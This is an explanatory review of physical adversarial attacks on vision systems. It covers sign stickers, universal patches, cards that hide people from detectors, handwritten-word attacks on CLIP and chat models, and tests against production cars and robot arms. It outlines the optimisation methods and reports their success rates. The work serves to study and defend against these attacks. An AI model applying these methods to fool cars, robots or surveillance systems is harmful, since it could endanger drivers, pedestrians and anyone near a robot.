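Here δ is the pattern, and the mask M confines it to the areas where the stickers will go. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets its weight. NPS is the non-printability score from the eyeglass study. The last term averages the loss for the target class y* over many images xᵢ of the sign. Some are photographs from different distances and angles, and others are copies with artificial changes in cropping and brightness. Tᵢ moves and turns the pattern to match the sign in each image. The researchers chose where to put the stickers by first attacking the whole sign with an L1 penalty and seeing where the changes gathered.

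They photographed the signs from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. An image counted as a success only if the classifier labelled it a speed limit sign, the chosen wrong answer, and also recognised a clean stop sign under the same conditions.

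| Attack | Classifier | Success from 15 fixed positions | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers imitating graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

A majority vote across frames would not have corrected these errors, because the classifiers got most frames wrong in the same way. The margin was sometimes small, however. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped every image by hand to match the pictures used in the optimisation. With roughly random crops, the attack's success rate fell to 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN.

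The cropping became the main point of dispute. In October 2017 the Illinois group ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the published pictures and videos. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported that both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that cropping tightly around a sign and resizing it to 32 by 32 pixels removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the image reaches the classifier. A detector has to find the sign itself, and its boxes are never exact, so the pattern keeps shifting within them. This is a fair criticism of the sticker experiment as a model of a car's vision system, but the stickers were designed to fool two classifiers, so their failure against other systems does not show that detectors are safe.

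Two months later, members of the same group built signs that did fool a detector. For Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they filmed a camera approaching stop signs and optimised one pattern to lower Faster R-CNN's average score for "stop sign" across many frames. All three of their patterns worked when they pasted them into new videos. As printed signs, two had little overall effect, while the third, which had by far the most extreme pattern, reduced detection to 37%, compared with 74% for ordinary signs nearby. Small stickers mostly failed. Eykholt and colleagues, meanwhile, reported that an improved version of their own stickers worked against YOLO. By the end of 2017, then, both sides had evidence that printed patterns can fool detectors, and they disagreed mainly about how large and conspicuous the patterns have to be. (Tests on production cars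 came later.)

### Putting the printer and camera inside the optimisation

Attackers who simulate a printer and camera have to allow for errors in the simulation, which usually produces visible patterns. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) used the real devices instead. At every step of an iterative attack, they printed the altered image on an office laser printer, photographed the page with a phone, cropped out the picture and ran it through ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier.

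Gradients can't be computed through the physical steps of printing and photographing an image, so Xu and colleagues used a shortcut called a straight-through estimator. If x is the original image, δ is the change made by the attack, and d stands for everything that printing, photographing and cropping do to an image, the classifier receives d(x + δ). Xu and colleagues computed the loss from the photograph but applied the gradient to the digital file as if d had changed nothing. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so the shortcut works as long as brightening a pixel in the file also brightens that spot in the photograph.

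They tested six images. ResNet-50 recognised five of the clean versions, both as files and as prints. The table shows how many it still recognised after the iterative attacks.

| ε | Ordinary attack, files | Ordinary attack, prints | Attack with printer and camera, files | Attack with printer and camera, prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
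| 16 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

With ε = 4, a change that people can hardly see, no print was recognised correctly, while the single-step version of the attack left two correct. Kurakin and colleagues had found the reverse in 2016, when iterative attacks survived printing worst. The new result suggests that those attacks failed because they had been fitted to the wrong image. Xu and colleagues call printing distortion the major obstacle to such attacks. Their results fit that view, but they did not measure the printer's effect separately from the camera's.

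The experiment was also very small. It used 113 printouts, each photographed once as a flat page, so it is unknown whether the same prints would work from another angle. Xu and colleagues left combining their shortcut with expectation over transformation to future work. But they extended the shortcut to rectangular patches in a driving simulator, where changes of at most 8 levels cut a detector's average precision from 43.3% to 4.2%. An ordinary attack with no limit on the change lowered it only to 38.7%.

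Printing a new page at every step is slow. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, replaced the printer with a projector that shines each new version of the pattern onto the object. They first confirmed that printing weakens patches. Their patches lowered detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 as digital images, but only to 0.90 as stickers, even when printed on a professional printer costing about $35,000. They also report that 99% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches, but 78% also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, so the 99% figure overstates the effect of printing. The largest differences show that effect more clearly, averaging 221 levels after printing and 75 between the repeated photographs.

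Projection worked much better in some conditions. It reduced YOLO's confidence in a stop sign to zero, whereas a printed patch left it at 1.00. But in 81 runs with a model car, the typical reduction was 77% at 1.5 metres and under 1% at half a metre. Beyond 1.5 metres, the detector missed the car even without a pattern, so the attack was strongest where the detector was already close to failing. The attack also needs a stationary object and a projector aimed at it.

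In other recent work, researchers measure a printer's colours once and build the result into the simulation. For *TRAP* (2026), an attack on robots, they printed and photographed a colour chart and trained a small network to predict how each colour would come out. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed stickers for vehicle roofs to hide the vehicles from overhead cameras. They scanned a printed chart of 216 colours and let the optimiser use only colours their printer could reproduce. In simulation, using the measured colours instead of a standard grid of colours strengthened the attack against some models and weakened it against others. They detected no effect with real printed stickers, but the test could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, so it could not exclude the 12.1% predicted in simulation.

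## How can one printed sticker fool a classifier in any scene?

The attacker optimises a single pattern over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles, until a classifier gives the same wrong answer almost whatever else is in view. Brown and colleagues published the method in December 2017. In their demonstration, the ImageNet classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

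Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames and the stop sign stickers also used visible patterns, but each was designed for a particular face or sign. The patch is not tied to any object. One person can design it and share the file online, and others can print and use it without knowing how it works.

### Replacing part of the picture

Instead of changing every pixel slightly, a patch replaces some of them completely and leaves the rest alone. If x is the original image, p is the patch, and m is a mask that equals 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, then the altered image is

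x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

There is no ε. The patch's pixel values only have to be valid colours, between 0 and 255.

A patch that covers a tenth of a mid-grey picture can change each pixel value it covers by about 127 levels. As a rough estimate, using the linear model that explained the fast gradient sign method earlier, this gives the attacker the same total effect as changing every value in the picture by about 13 levels, which is close to the largest change in the printing experiment.

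To train the patch, Brown and colleagues define a patch application operator, A(p, x, l, t). It applies the transformations t, such as a rotation and a change of size, to the patch p, and then pastes the result onto the image x at location l. The best patch is the one that solves

maximise E_{x∼X, t∼T, l∼L} [ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here ŷ is the target class, X is a set of training photographs, and T and L are the ranges of transformations and locations. This is expectation over transformation with an added average over photographs.

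In one training step for a toaster patch, the computer might randomly pick a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a spot near the upper left corner, a small size and a rotation of 12 degrees. It shrinks and turns the current patch, pastes it in and runs the picture through the classifier, which gives "toaster" a probability of 0.02, whose logarithm is −3.9. The computer then finds the gradient of this logarithm with respect to the patch's pixel values and moves them slightly in the direction that raises it. It doesn't change the rest of the photograph, because the attacker will not control the scene. The next step uses another photograph and another placement, so a change that helps only in this scene brings no lasting benefit.

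Without the averaging, a patch can fail when it is moved even slightly. In *LaVAN*, Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) optimised some small patches for a single picture and a single location. When they moved such a patch by one pixel, the classifier returned to the original label with high confidence.

Brown and colleagues describe their patch as universal, robust and targeted. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) define a universal attack as a single change that fools a model on all or most inputs. Earlier universal perturbations altered every pixel of the image, and nobody had reported results for them in the physical world. The patch is robust because it keeps working when its size, position or angle changes, within limits. The printable version comes with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. The patch is targeted because it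 is designed to make the classifier output one chosen class, here "toaster".

### Tests on five classifiers

The main tests were digital and used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19.

| Attack | Patch optimised on | Patch tested on |
|---|---|---|
| White-box ensemble | All five models together | The same five, averaged |
| White-box single model | One model | The same model |
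| Black-box | Four models | The fifth model |

As a control, Brown and colleagues also pasted in a picture of a real toaster. They tested each patch size on 400 randomly chosen test images, placing the patch at a random location in each. With a sample of that size, chance can shift the measured success rate by up to about five percentage points. The optimised patches beat the toaster picture by far more than that, so the attack does more than add a toaster to the scene.

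The patches had to be fairly large. Karmon and colleagues read the results to mean that a white-box patch must cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time, and that a disguised one must cover about 35%. To disguise the patch, Brown and colleagues kept it close to a tie-dye pattern while optimising it and cut it to the shape of a peace sign, and it kept much of its effectiveness. They argue that a sticker need not go unnoticed, because many systems run without anyone checking each image, and people who see it may take it for art.

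There is less evidence from real scenes. The banana test was a white-box attack because VGG16 was one of the five models used to make the sticker. Brown and colleagues give no success rate over a larger set of real scenes. They also tried the sticker on Demitasse, an image-recognition phone app they had not used in making it. The sticker fooled the app only when it filled a large part of the picture, which may be partly because they had not restricted the patch to colours that print well.

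Patches are still often criticized for degrading when printed and for looking odd. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, avoided both problems by using ordinary cartoon-style stickers and choosing only where on a face to put them and at what angle. They found good positions by sending trial images to a face recognition system and reading its scores. In their best physical test, the system misidentified the wearer in 98.46% of video frames while the wearer's head moved. But the search has to be repeated for each face, so the method lacks the universality of the 2017 patch.

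### Does the patch win because it stands out?

Brown and colleagues explain the patch's success by how image classifiers are trained. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so a network learns to find the most prominent, or salient, item. They believe the patch is much more salient to the network than any real object.

Karmon and colleagues tested this idea with patches that covered only about 2% of the image and did not touch the main object. They optimised patches for 14 target classes and pasted them into the corner of each of 100 new photographs. Inception v3 ranked the target class first 74% of the time.

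They then had a computer alter the whole picture in small steps until the network returned to the original label, and recorded where the alterations fell. If the network was responding only to the patch, the alterations should have fallen mostly there. In a picture of a killer whale that the network had labelled "baseball", many fell on the patch, but many others fell on the whale's body. In two other pictures, which the network had labelled "iPod" and "tree frog", the alterations mostly fell outside the patch.

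This evidence against the salience explanation is weaker than it looks. Karmon and colleagues show only a few pictures, and the method finds the places where a small change would do most to restore the correct label, which need not be the places that caused the error. The patch must have caused the error, because nothing else in the picture had changed. But if the patch's effect is so strong that small alterations hardly weaken it, the method will highlight other parts of the picture.

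Heatmaps have a similar problem. Grad-CAM, a widely used tool, highlights the regions of a picture that contribute most to a class's score. According to *AdvRain* (2023), it usually highlights ordinary adversarial patches, as the salience explanation would suggest. But *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes patches optimised both to fool the classifier and to stay out of the heatmap. A patch can therefore succeed without appearing salient in Grad-CAM, though this may reflect the tool's limits more than the patch's actual salience.

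Karmon and colleagues' baseball patch worked more than 90% of the time on most kinds of picture, while their volcano patch usually worked less than 25% of the time. On pictures of academic gowns, the baseball patch worked only 18% of the time, and the other patches almost never did. So the rest of the scene still affects whether a patch works, at least when the patch is this small. The patch seems to add strong evidence for its own class, but other evidence in the picture can sometimes outweigh it.

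### Patches against object detectors

Brown and colleagues predicted from the salience explanation that a detector would label a toaster patch "toaster" and treat the rest of the scene as usual, because a detector does not have to choose one object.

In *DPatch*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) pasted the original toaster patch into a scene and ran the detector Faster R-CNN, which still recognised all the objects. They point out that the detector examines about 20,000 candidate regions, far more than a patch made for a classifier can affect. The result agrees with the prediction, though they show it only as an example.

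They then optimised a patch against the detector itself, so that the detector would treat the patch as the only object in the picture. They measured the effect with mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. A 20-by-20-pixel patch in the corner, aimed at the class "tv", cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 75.1% to 1.0%. Patches aimed at other classes worked less well, and one aimed at "boat" cut mAP only to 33.5%.

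Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, noticed that these patches could not be printed, because Liu and colleagues had never limited the pixel values to valid colours. With that limit, and with random positions, sizes and angles, the DPatch method lowered the mAP of the detector YOLOv3 only from 55.4% to 39.6%. Lee and Kolter lowered it to 13.8% by maximising the detector's error on the real objects instead. When they printed their patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam, YOLOv3 stopped detecting objects that the patch did not touch. The effect was weaker on objects further from the patch, and objects that the detector had recognised with high confidence were sometimes still detected.

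False detections on the patch itself lower mAP, so a lower score does not prove that a detector misses real objects. Such detections would be compatible with Brown and colleagues' prediction. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) therefore excluded all false detections that overlapped the patch. They placed a patch covering less than 6% of the image in the top left corner and optimised it to hide one category, such as trains, using only pictures in which no object of that category touched the patch. YOLOv2's mAP still fell from 76.0% to 55.4%, while white squares and random noise had no such effect.

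Saha and colleagues conclude that the detector uses an object's surroundings as evidence of what the object is, so a patch can hide an object by changing its surroundings. A detector trained to rely less on context resisted the attack better, which supports this conclusion. The prediction therefore holds for a patch made for a classifier, but not for patches in general.

The best-known patch of this kind hides people. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé designed a card about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold in front of their body. They compared three versions. The first lowered YOLOv2's "objectness" score, its estimate that a region contains any object. The second lowered the score for the class "person", and the third lowered the product of the two scores. The table shows the share of people that YOLOv2 still detected when the researchers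 pasted each card into photographs. The share without a card is 100% by definition, because YOLOv2's own detections were the reference.

| Card | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Lowers the "person" score | 77.6% |
| Lowers both scores | 39.3% |
| Lowers the objectness score | 26.5% |

One of the patches that lowered both scores came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. This resembles the toaster patch, where a strong signal for one class overpowers another. The most effective card instead made the detector treat the region as empty. Because the card covers part of the person, this experiment provides little evidence about whether a patch can affect the rest of a scene.

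Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed card and report that it worked quite well, but give no success rate. The card had to be near the middle of the body, and the card did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Other groups later printed such patterns on T-shirts, according to *DetectorGuard* (2021). The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), covers 94 physical attacks, including some on systems that estimate depth or movement.

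### Handwritten labels

OpenAI's researchers found an attack in 2021 that needs no optimisation. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures paired with text, classifies an image by comparing it with a list of written labels and choosing the closest match. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) showed that some of CLIP's artificial neurons respond both to a thing and to its written name. CLIP therefore classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod, as The Decoder reported. One neuron responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", so dollar signs over a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI calls these typographic attacks and compares them to the adversarial patch, except that they need only pen and paper.

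Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a large scale in *SCAM*. They took 1,162 photographs of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and made a control version of each photograph by painting over the word in the note's colour. Every model had to choose between the object and the written word. Across 99 models of CLIP's general type, the words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average, and larger notes lowered it further. They also tested chat models that accept images, and some of these models appear in the lower rows of the table.

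| Model | Accuracy with blank note | Accuracy with written word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models process images with the CLIP network in the second row, but the one with the larger language model lost far less accuracy. A better language model can evidently make up for some of the weakness in the image network. Size alone does not guarantee this, since a Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored only 71.0%. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because its two answer choices don't include "a clock next to a note that says taxi".

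A misleading word in an image fools a model mainly through its meaning. Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, edited the misleading text in 600 pairs of images and questions and gave them to two open models. With the text unedited, the models' accuracy was 57%. Blurring, fading, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font, raised accuracy to only 65%. Removing the text or replacing it with something neutral or meaningless raised accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% for clean images. An adversarial patch works in nearly the opposite way, since its effect depends on a precise pattern that means little to people.

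This finding also suggests a defence. The QuISE method makes two copies of the image, replaces the suspicious text in each with a different irrelevant word, and accepts a new answer only if both copies produce it. It corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused and spoiled about 1% or less of the correct answers. *Dyslexify* (2025) traces the weakness in CLIP to a small number of attention heads, components that pass information between parts of the image. Switching them off makes CLIP much more resistant without retraining. Neither defence removes the problem from models already in use.

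*Not What You Asked For* (2026) tested printed words against a household robot that uses CLIP. Newer chat models can also be misled. In *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026), researchers wrote text across pictures and asked models including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 whether each picture was real or fake. Random text caused some errors, but labels and instructions misled the models more consistently.

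## Do printed attacks work on today's cars and robots?

Some do, but success against one system is a poor predictor of success against another. In a test on four production cars, most attempts to hide a road sign failed completely, while two worked every time on one car. Robots controlled by newer AI models look more vulnerable, although most of the evidence comes from simulators.

### Hiding signs from production cars

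The 2017 stop-sign stickers fooled classifiers that researchers had trained themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried similar attacks on cars that anyone can buy. They borrowed or rented four models from 2023 and 2024, all of which read road signs with a camera and show them to the driver. The four were among these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper doesn't reveal which car gave which result.

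Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that hide a sign by sticking printed patches on it. RP2 comes from the group behind the 2017 stickers. The cars' software is secret, so the researchers optimised each attack against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. This gave six patch designs for each type of sign. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, including one that recognises both, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign type and patch design. The researchers tested each combination in three drives.

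| Car | Sign | Designs that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 |

Twenty-eight combinations had no effect, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. Success on research models was evidently a poor guide to success on the road. The two designs that worked, one from RP2 and one from SIB, hid the stop sign from car 2 on all three drives, though the original papers had reported transfer rates of only 18.9% for RP2 and 46.1% for SIB. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, and its inventors had also fooled an unnamed commercial car with it, but it failed against all four cars here.

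The two averages are not directly comparable, because the original papers mostly counted video frames in which the attack worked, while Wang and colleagues counted whole drives. Three drives are also a very small sample. A patch that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight, which could explain a few of the 28 failures but hardly all of them.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, while they tested one model from each of four brands.

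An attack counted as a success if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The test shows that a patch can keep a driver's aid from displaying a sign, but not whether any car would have driven through a junction as a result. It covered only attacks that hide signs, not attacks that make a car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, which was the aim of the 2017 stickers.

### Cars that remember signs

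Wang and colleagues suspect that many attacks failed because of a design they call spatial memorisation, in which a car that has detected a sign stores its type and position until the car has driven past. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory every time, and car 1 never did. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically drops an object within three seconds of losing it.

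This memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. It makes faking a sign easier, because one false detection is enough. If an approach contains m independent moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p, then

chance of hiding a sign = pᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

Suppose that a hiding attack works 90% of the time at each moment, and a faking attack only 10% of the time.

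| Moments | Hiding, 90% at each | Faking, 10% at each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |

With ten moments, the attack that looked nine times weaker succeeds almost twice as often.

In practice the moments are not independent, because a patch that fools the car at 20 metres will probably still fool it at 19. If all ten moments always had the same outcome, hiding would work 90% of the time and faking 10%, the same as with a single moment. Real cars presumably fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

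The number of moments is m = d/(v·t), where d is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is how long it must detect a sign before storing it in memory. Wang and colleagues used a version of the formula in which the success rate can vary with distance. They printed the three attacks, tested them outdoors against the detectors they were designed for, and estimated how well they would work against a car with this kind of memory.

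| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2 fooled the detector in nearly every frame from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A high average success rate doesn't help the attacker if the car detects the sign correctly even once as it approaches.

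Memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on real cars. Car 1 had no such memory, and it still recognised the stop sign on every drive. Car 2, the only car that the attacks fooled, did have it. Perhaps the manufacturers' detectors differ too much from the public ones for most patches to transfer.

The test conditions also favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach takes about 22 seconds at that speed and less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. By their formula, a slower car gets more chances to detect the sign, so the same patches might work better in normal traffic.

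### Faking signs

If the formula is roughly right, fake signs should be the more serious problem for cars with memory. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, report results that fit this prediction. They used an image generator to design pictures that look like logos or graffiti to people but that sign recognition systems classify as road signs. Such a picture could appear on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van, so the attacker needn't touch a real sign.

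The pictures succeeded 83.3% of the time on average in physical tests that varied distance, angle and lighting. Ma and colleagues report a 97% success rate against the commercial systems of two leading car brands, using two types of sign. That is far higher than the 6.67% for hiding, but the two studies used different attacks and may not have tested the same cars, so memory may account for only part of the gap.

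A false stop sign could make an automated car brake for no reason. In a separate test of a complete driving system, the pictures caused unnecessary emergency stops every time, while earlier attacks never did.

### Patches against simulated robots

Many newer robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction such as "put the bread in the basket" into movements. Their errors can build up, unlike errors in classifying a single photograph, because a wrong movement changes the scene the robot has to work from next.

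Most studies use LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten household-style tasks. In *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), researchers mainly at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore optimised a patch covering about 5% of the image against a model called OpenVLA, then tested it on other models. The patch cut the share of completed tasks from 98.25% to 5.75% on a close relative of OpenVLA, but only from 92% to 86% on π0, which has a different design and different training data. As with the cars, the attack's success on other models depended heavily on how closely they resembled the one used to make it.

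Lu and colleagues ran even the tests they label "physical" in the simulator. The label means they made the patch with a model trained on recordings of real robots. This patch was weaker, and the close relative of OpenVLA still completed 40.25% of its tasks.

A patch can also cause failures just by being there. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *One Patch, Many Policies* by using a randomly patterned patch of the same size in the same place as a control. They laid each patch, 25 centimetres square, under an object the robot had to handle. They optimised the attack pattern against one robot model, FastWAM, and tested it on that model and four others, with 400 simulated attempts per model and condition. The table gives the share of tasks completed, using the version of their patch that worked best on FastWAM.

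| Robot model | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.50% | 62.25% | 32.50% |
| LaWAM | 99.00% | 92.25% | 36.75% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50% | 86.00% | 38.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.50% | 50.00% |
| π0 | 93.00% | 76.25% | 26.00% |

FastWAM's success rate fell by 63 percentage points with the optimised patch. The random patch alone lowered it by 33 points, so the optimised pattern accounts for only the other 30, about half the drop. On the tasks that test spatial relations, FastWAM completed 55% with the random patch and 49% with the optimised one. With 100 attempts each, that difference could easily be chance.

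The random patch hurt the other four models much less, and most of their losses came from the optimised pattern. LaWAM, for example, lost 7 points with the random patch and another 55 with the optimised pattern. The control therefore strengthens the evidence that the attack transfers, but it also shows that FastWAM is fragile more generally.

The patch's position also mattered. When Liu and colleagues moved the optimised patch to other parts of the table, FastWAM completed between 73% and 86% of its tasks. A random pattern under the right object did more harm than an optimised one elsewhere. In tasks with two objects, they put the patch under the second, and the five models completed only 7 of 300 attempts. In 265 of the 293 failures, the robot had already dealt with the first object correctly, so an attacker could largely choose which step failed by choosing where to put the patch.

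Removing a patch does not always undo the damage. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the researchers removed a digital patch two seconds after it had begun to affect a simulated robot. The robot then finished 36.2% of its tasks, compared with 95.7% after a random patch. The researchers also added random errors to the robot's movements, matching the size of the errors the patch had caused, and the robot still finished 89.9%. The optimised patch had evidently left the robot or the objects in positions unusually hard to recover from. But the patch stayed at a fixed place in both camera images, and a printed sheet on a table could not do that because one of the cameras was on the robot's wrist.

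### Patches against real robot arms

The clearest measurements on a physical robot come from *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assumed an attacker who sees only the start of the robot's movement and must design one fixed patch for the rest of it. The attacker still needs some information from inside the model. They printed a patch 18 centimetres square, stood it in the workspace facing an overhead camera, and ran OpenVLA on an industrial arm. Each figure comes from 50 attempts.

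| Task | No patch | Printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move a toy tiger between two bowls | 58% | 8% |

These drops are far too large to be chance, and they show that a printed object in view can stop a real robot from doing its job. But the comparison has no random patch, so it doesn't show how much of the drop any bright square in the same place would have caused, which is a reasonable concern after FastWAM's result.

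In simulation, blurring or compressing the camera image barely weakened this attack. The robot failed 81.0% of its tasks with unprocessed images and about 80% with blurred or compressed ones. But in the 2016 experiments, blur and compression had undone most of the subtler attacks, which relied on faint changes to every pixel.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, made patches that look like ordinary pictures. In simulation, OpenVLA failed 23.5% of its tasks with no patch, 39.5% with a harmless picture as a control, and 86.0% with an optimised patch, even though the attacker could observe only the robot's chosen actions. This version of the attack is easy to overrate, because making one patch takes 204,800 queries to the robot's model by default.

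They also printed a patch and placed it in view of a real robot arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stops, although the demonstration does not show whether a harmless picture would have done the same. The quick recovery is consistent with the lasting damage that Wu and colleagues found, because a frozen arm leaves everything in place and can resume its task. Liu and colleagues report that their printed patches also disrupted a real robot, but their main paper gives no success rates for those tests.

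*Not What You Asked For* tested printed words, which could mislead a robot through their meaning. The patches described above don't rely on readable commands, but Lu and colleagues tried to give theirs a similar effect by making the model's internal representation of the patch resemble phrases such as "pick up" and "left". This seems to have added little to the attack. In one transfer test, the robot completed 61.5% of its tasks when the attack included this component and 63.5% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

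Researchers staged all of these attacks in simulators, laboratories or places closed to traffic, so the results are not evidence that anyone has used a printed attack against a car or robot in ordinary service.

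## Can an added pattern make a classifier do a different job?

The attacks described so far make a model fail at its own task. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues instead got ImageNet classifiers to do well at new tasks, including counting squares and reading handwritten digits, without changing the models' parameters. They surrounded each picture from the new task with a fixed pattern and used a list to translate the classifier's answers, so that "tiger shark", for example, meant "four squares". They call this method adversarial reprogramming and the pattern an adversarial program.

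The adversarial patch also uses one pattern for every image, but a good toaster patch makes the classifier answer "toaster" whatever else is in view. An adversarial program has to make the answer depend on the picture inside the pattern, in a way the attacker chooses. The attacker doesn't need to know the right answer for a new picture, because the model computes it.

### The two mappings and the program

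A classifier f takes a large photograph and returns an ImageNet label. The attacker has small pictures x̃ and wants to know something else about them, g(x̃), such as the number of squares. The input mapping, h_f, turns a small picture into an image the classifier accepts. The output mapping, h_g, turns the classifier's label into an answer to the new task. The attack works if, for nearly every picture,

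h_g( f( h_f(x̃) ) ) = g(x̃)

A complicated enough input or output mapping could solve the new task by itself, and the classifier would contribute nothing. Elsayed and colleagues kept both mappings very simple, which rules this out. The input mapping places the small picture in the middle of a larger image and fills the rest with the program. The output mapping is a fixed list of labels and their new meanings.

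The program is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W is a grid of 299 by 299 points with three adjustable numbers at each, one per colour. The attacker trains only W. M is a mask of the same size, with 0 in the middle, where the small picture goes, and 1 everywhere else. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two grids entry by entry, so the program is 0 in the middle whatever W contains there. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, the range these classifiers use for pixel values instead of 0 to 255. An entry of 0 in W gives mid-grey, 1 gives 0.76 (about 225 on the usual scale), and 3 gives 0.995 (about 254).

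The combined image is

X_adv = X̃ + P

where X̃ is the small picture in the middle of an otherwise empty image of full size. Since P is 0 in the middle and X̃ is 0 everywhere else, the addition simply puts a frame around the picture. The attack doesn't depend on the mask, which Elsayed and colleagues used only to make the program's effect easier to see. There is no ε either, because the frame does not have to be faint.

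To train the program, the computer looks for the W that solves

minimise −log p( ℓ(y) | X_adv ) + λ‖W‖²

Here y is the correct answer for a training picture, ℓ(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for that answer, and p is the probability the classifier gives to that label. The second term penalizes extreme values in W to reduce overfitting, where a program works well on the training pictures but less well on new ones. In this term, ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries in W, and λ, which was 0.01 or 0.05 in most of the experiments, sets the weight of the penalty. The computer adjusts W in small steps over many pictures, much as it does when training a patch.

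### Counting squares

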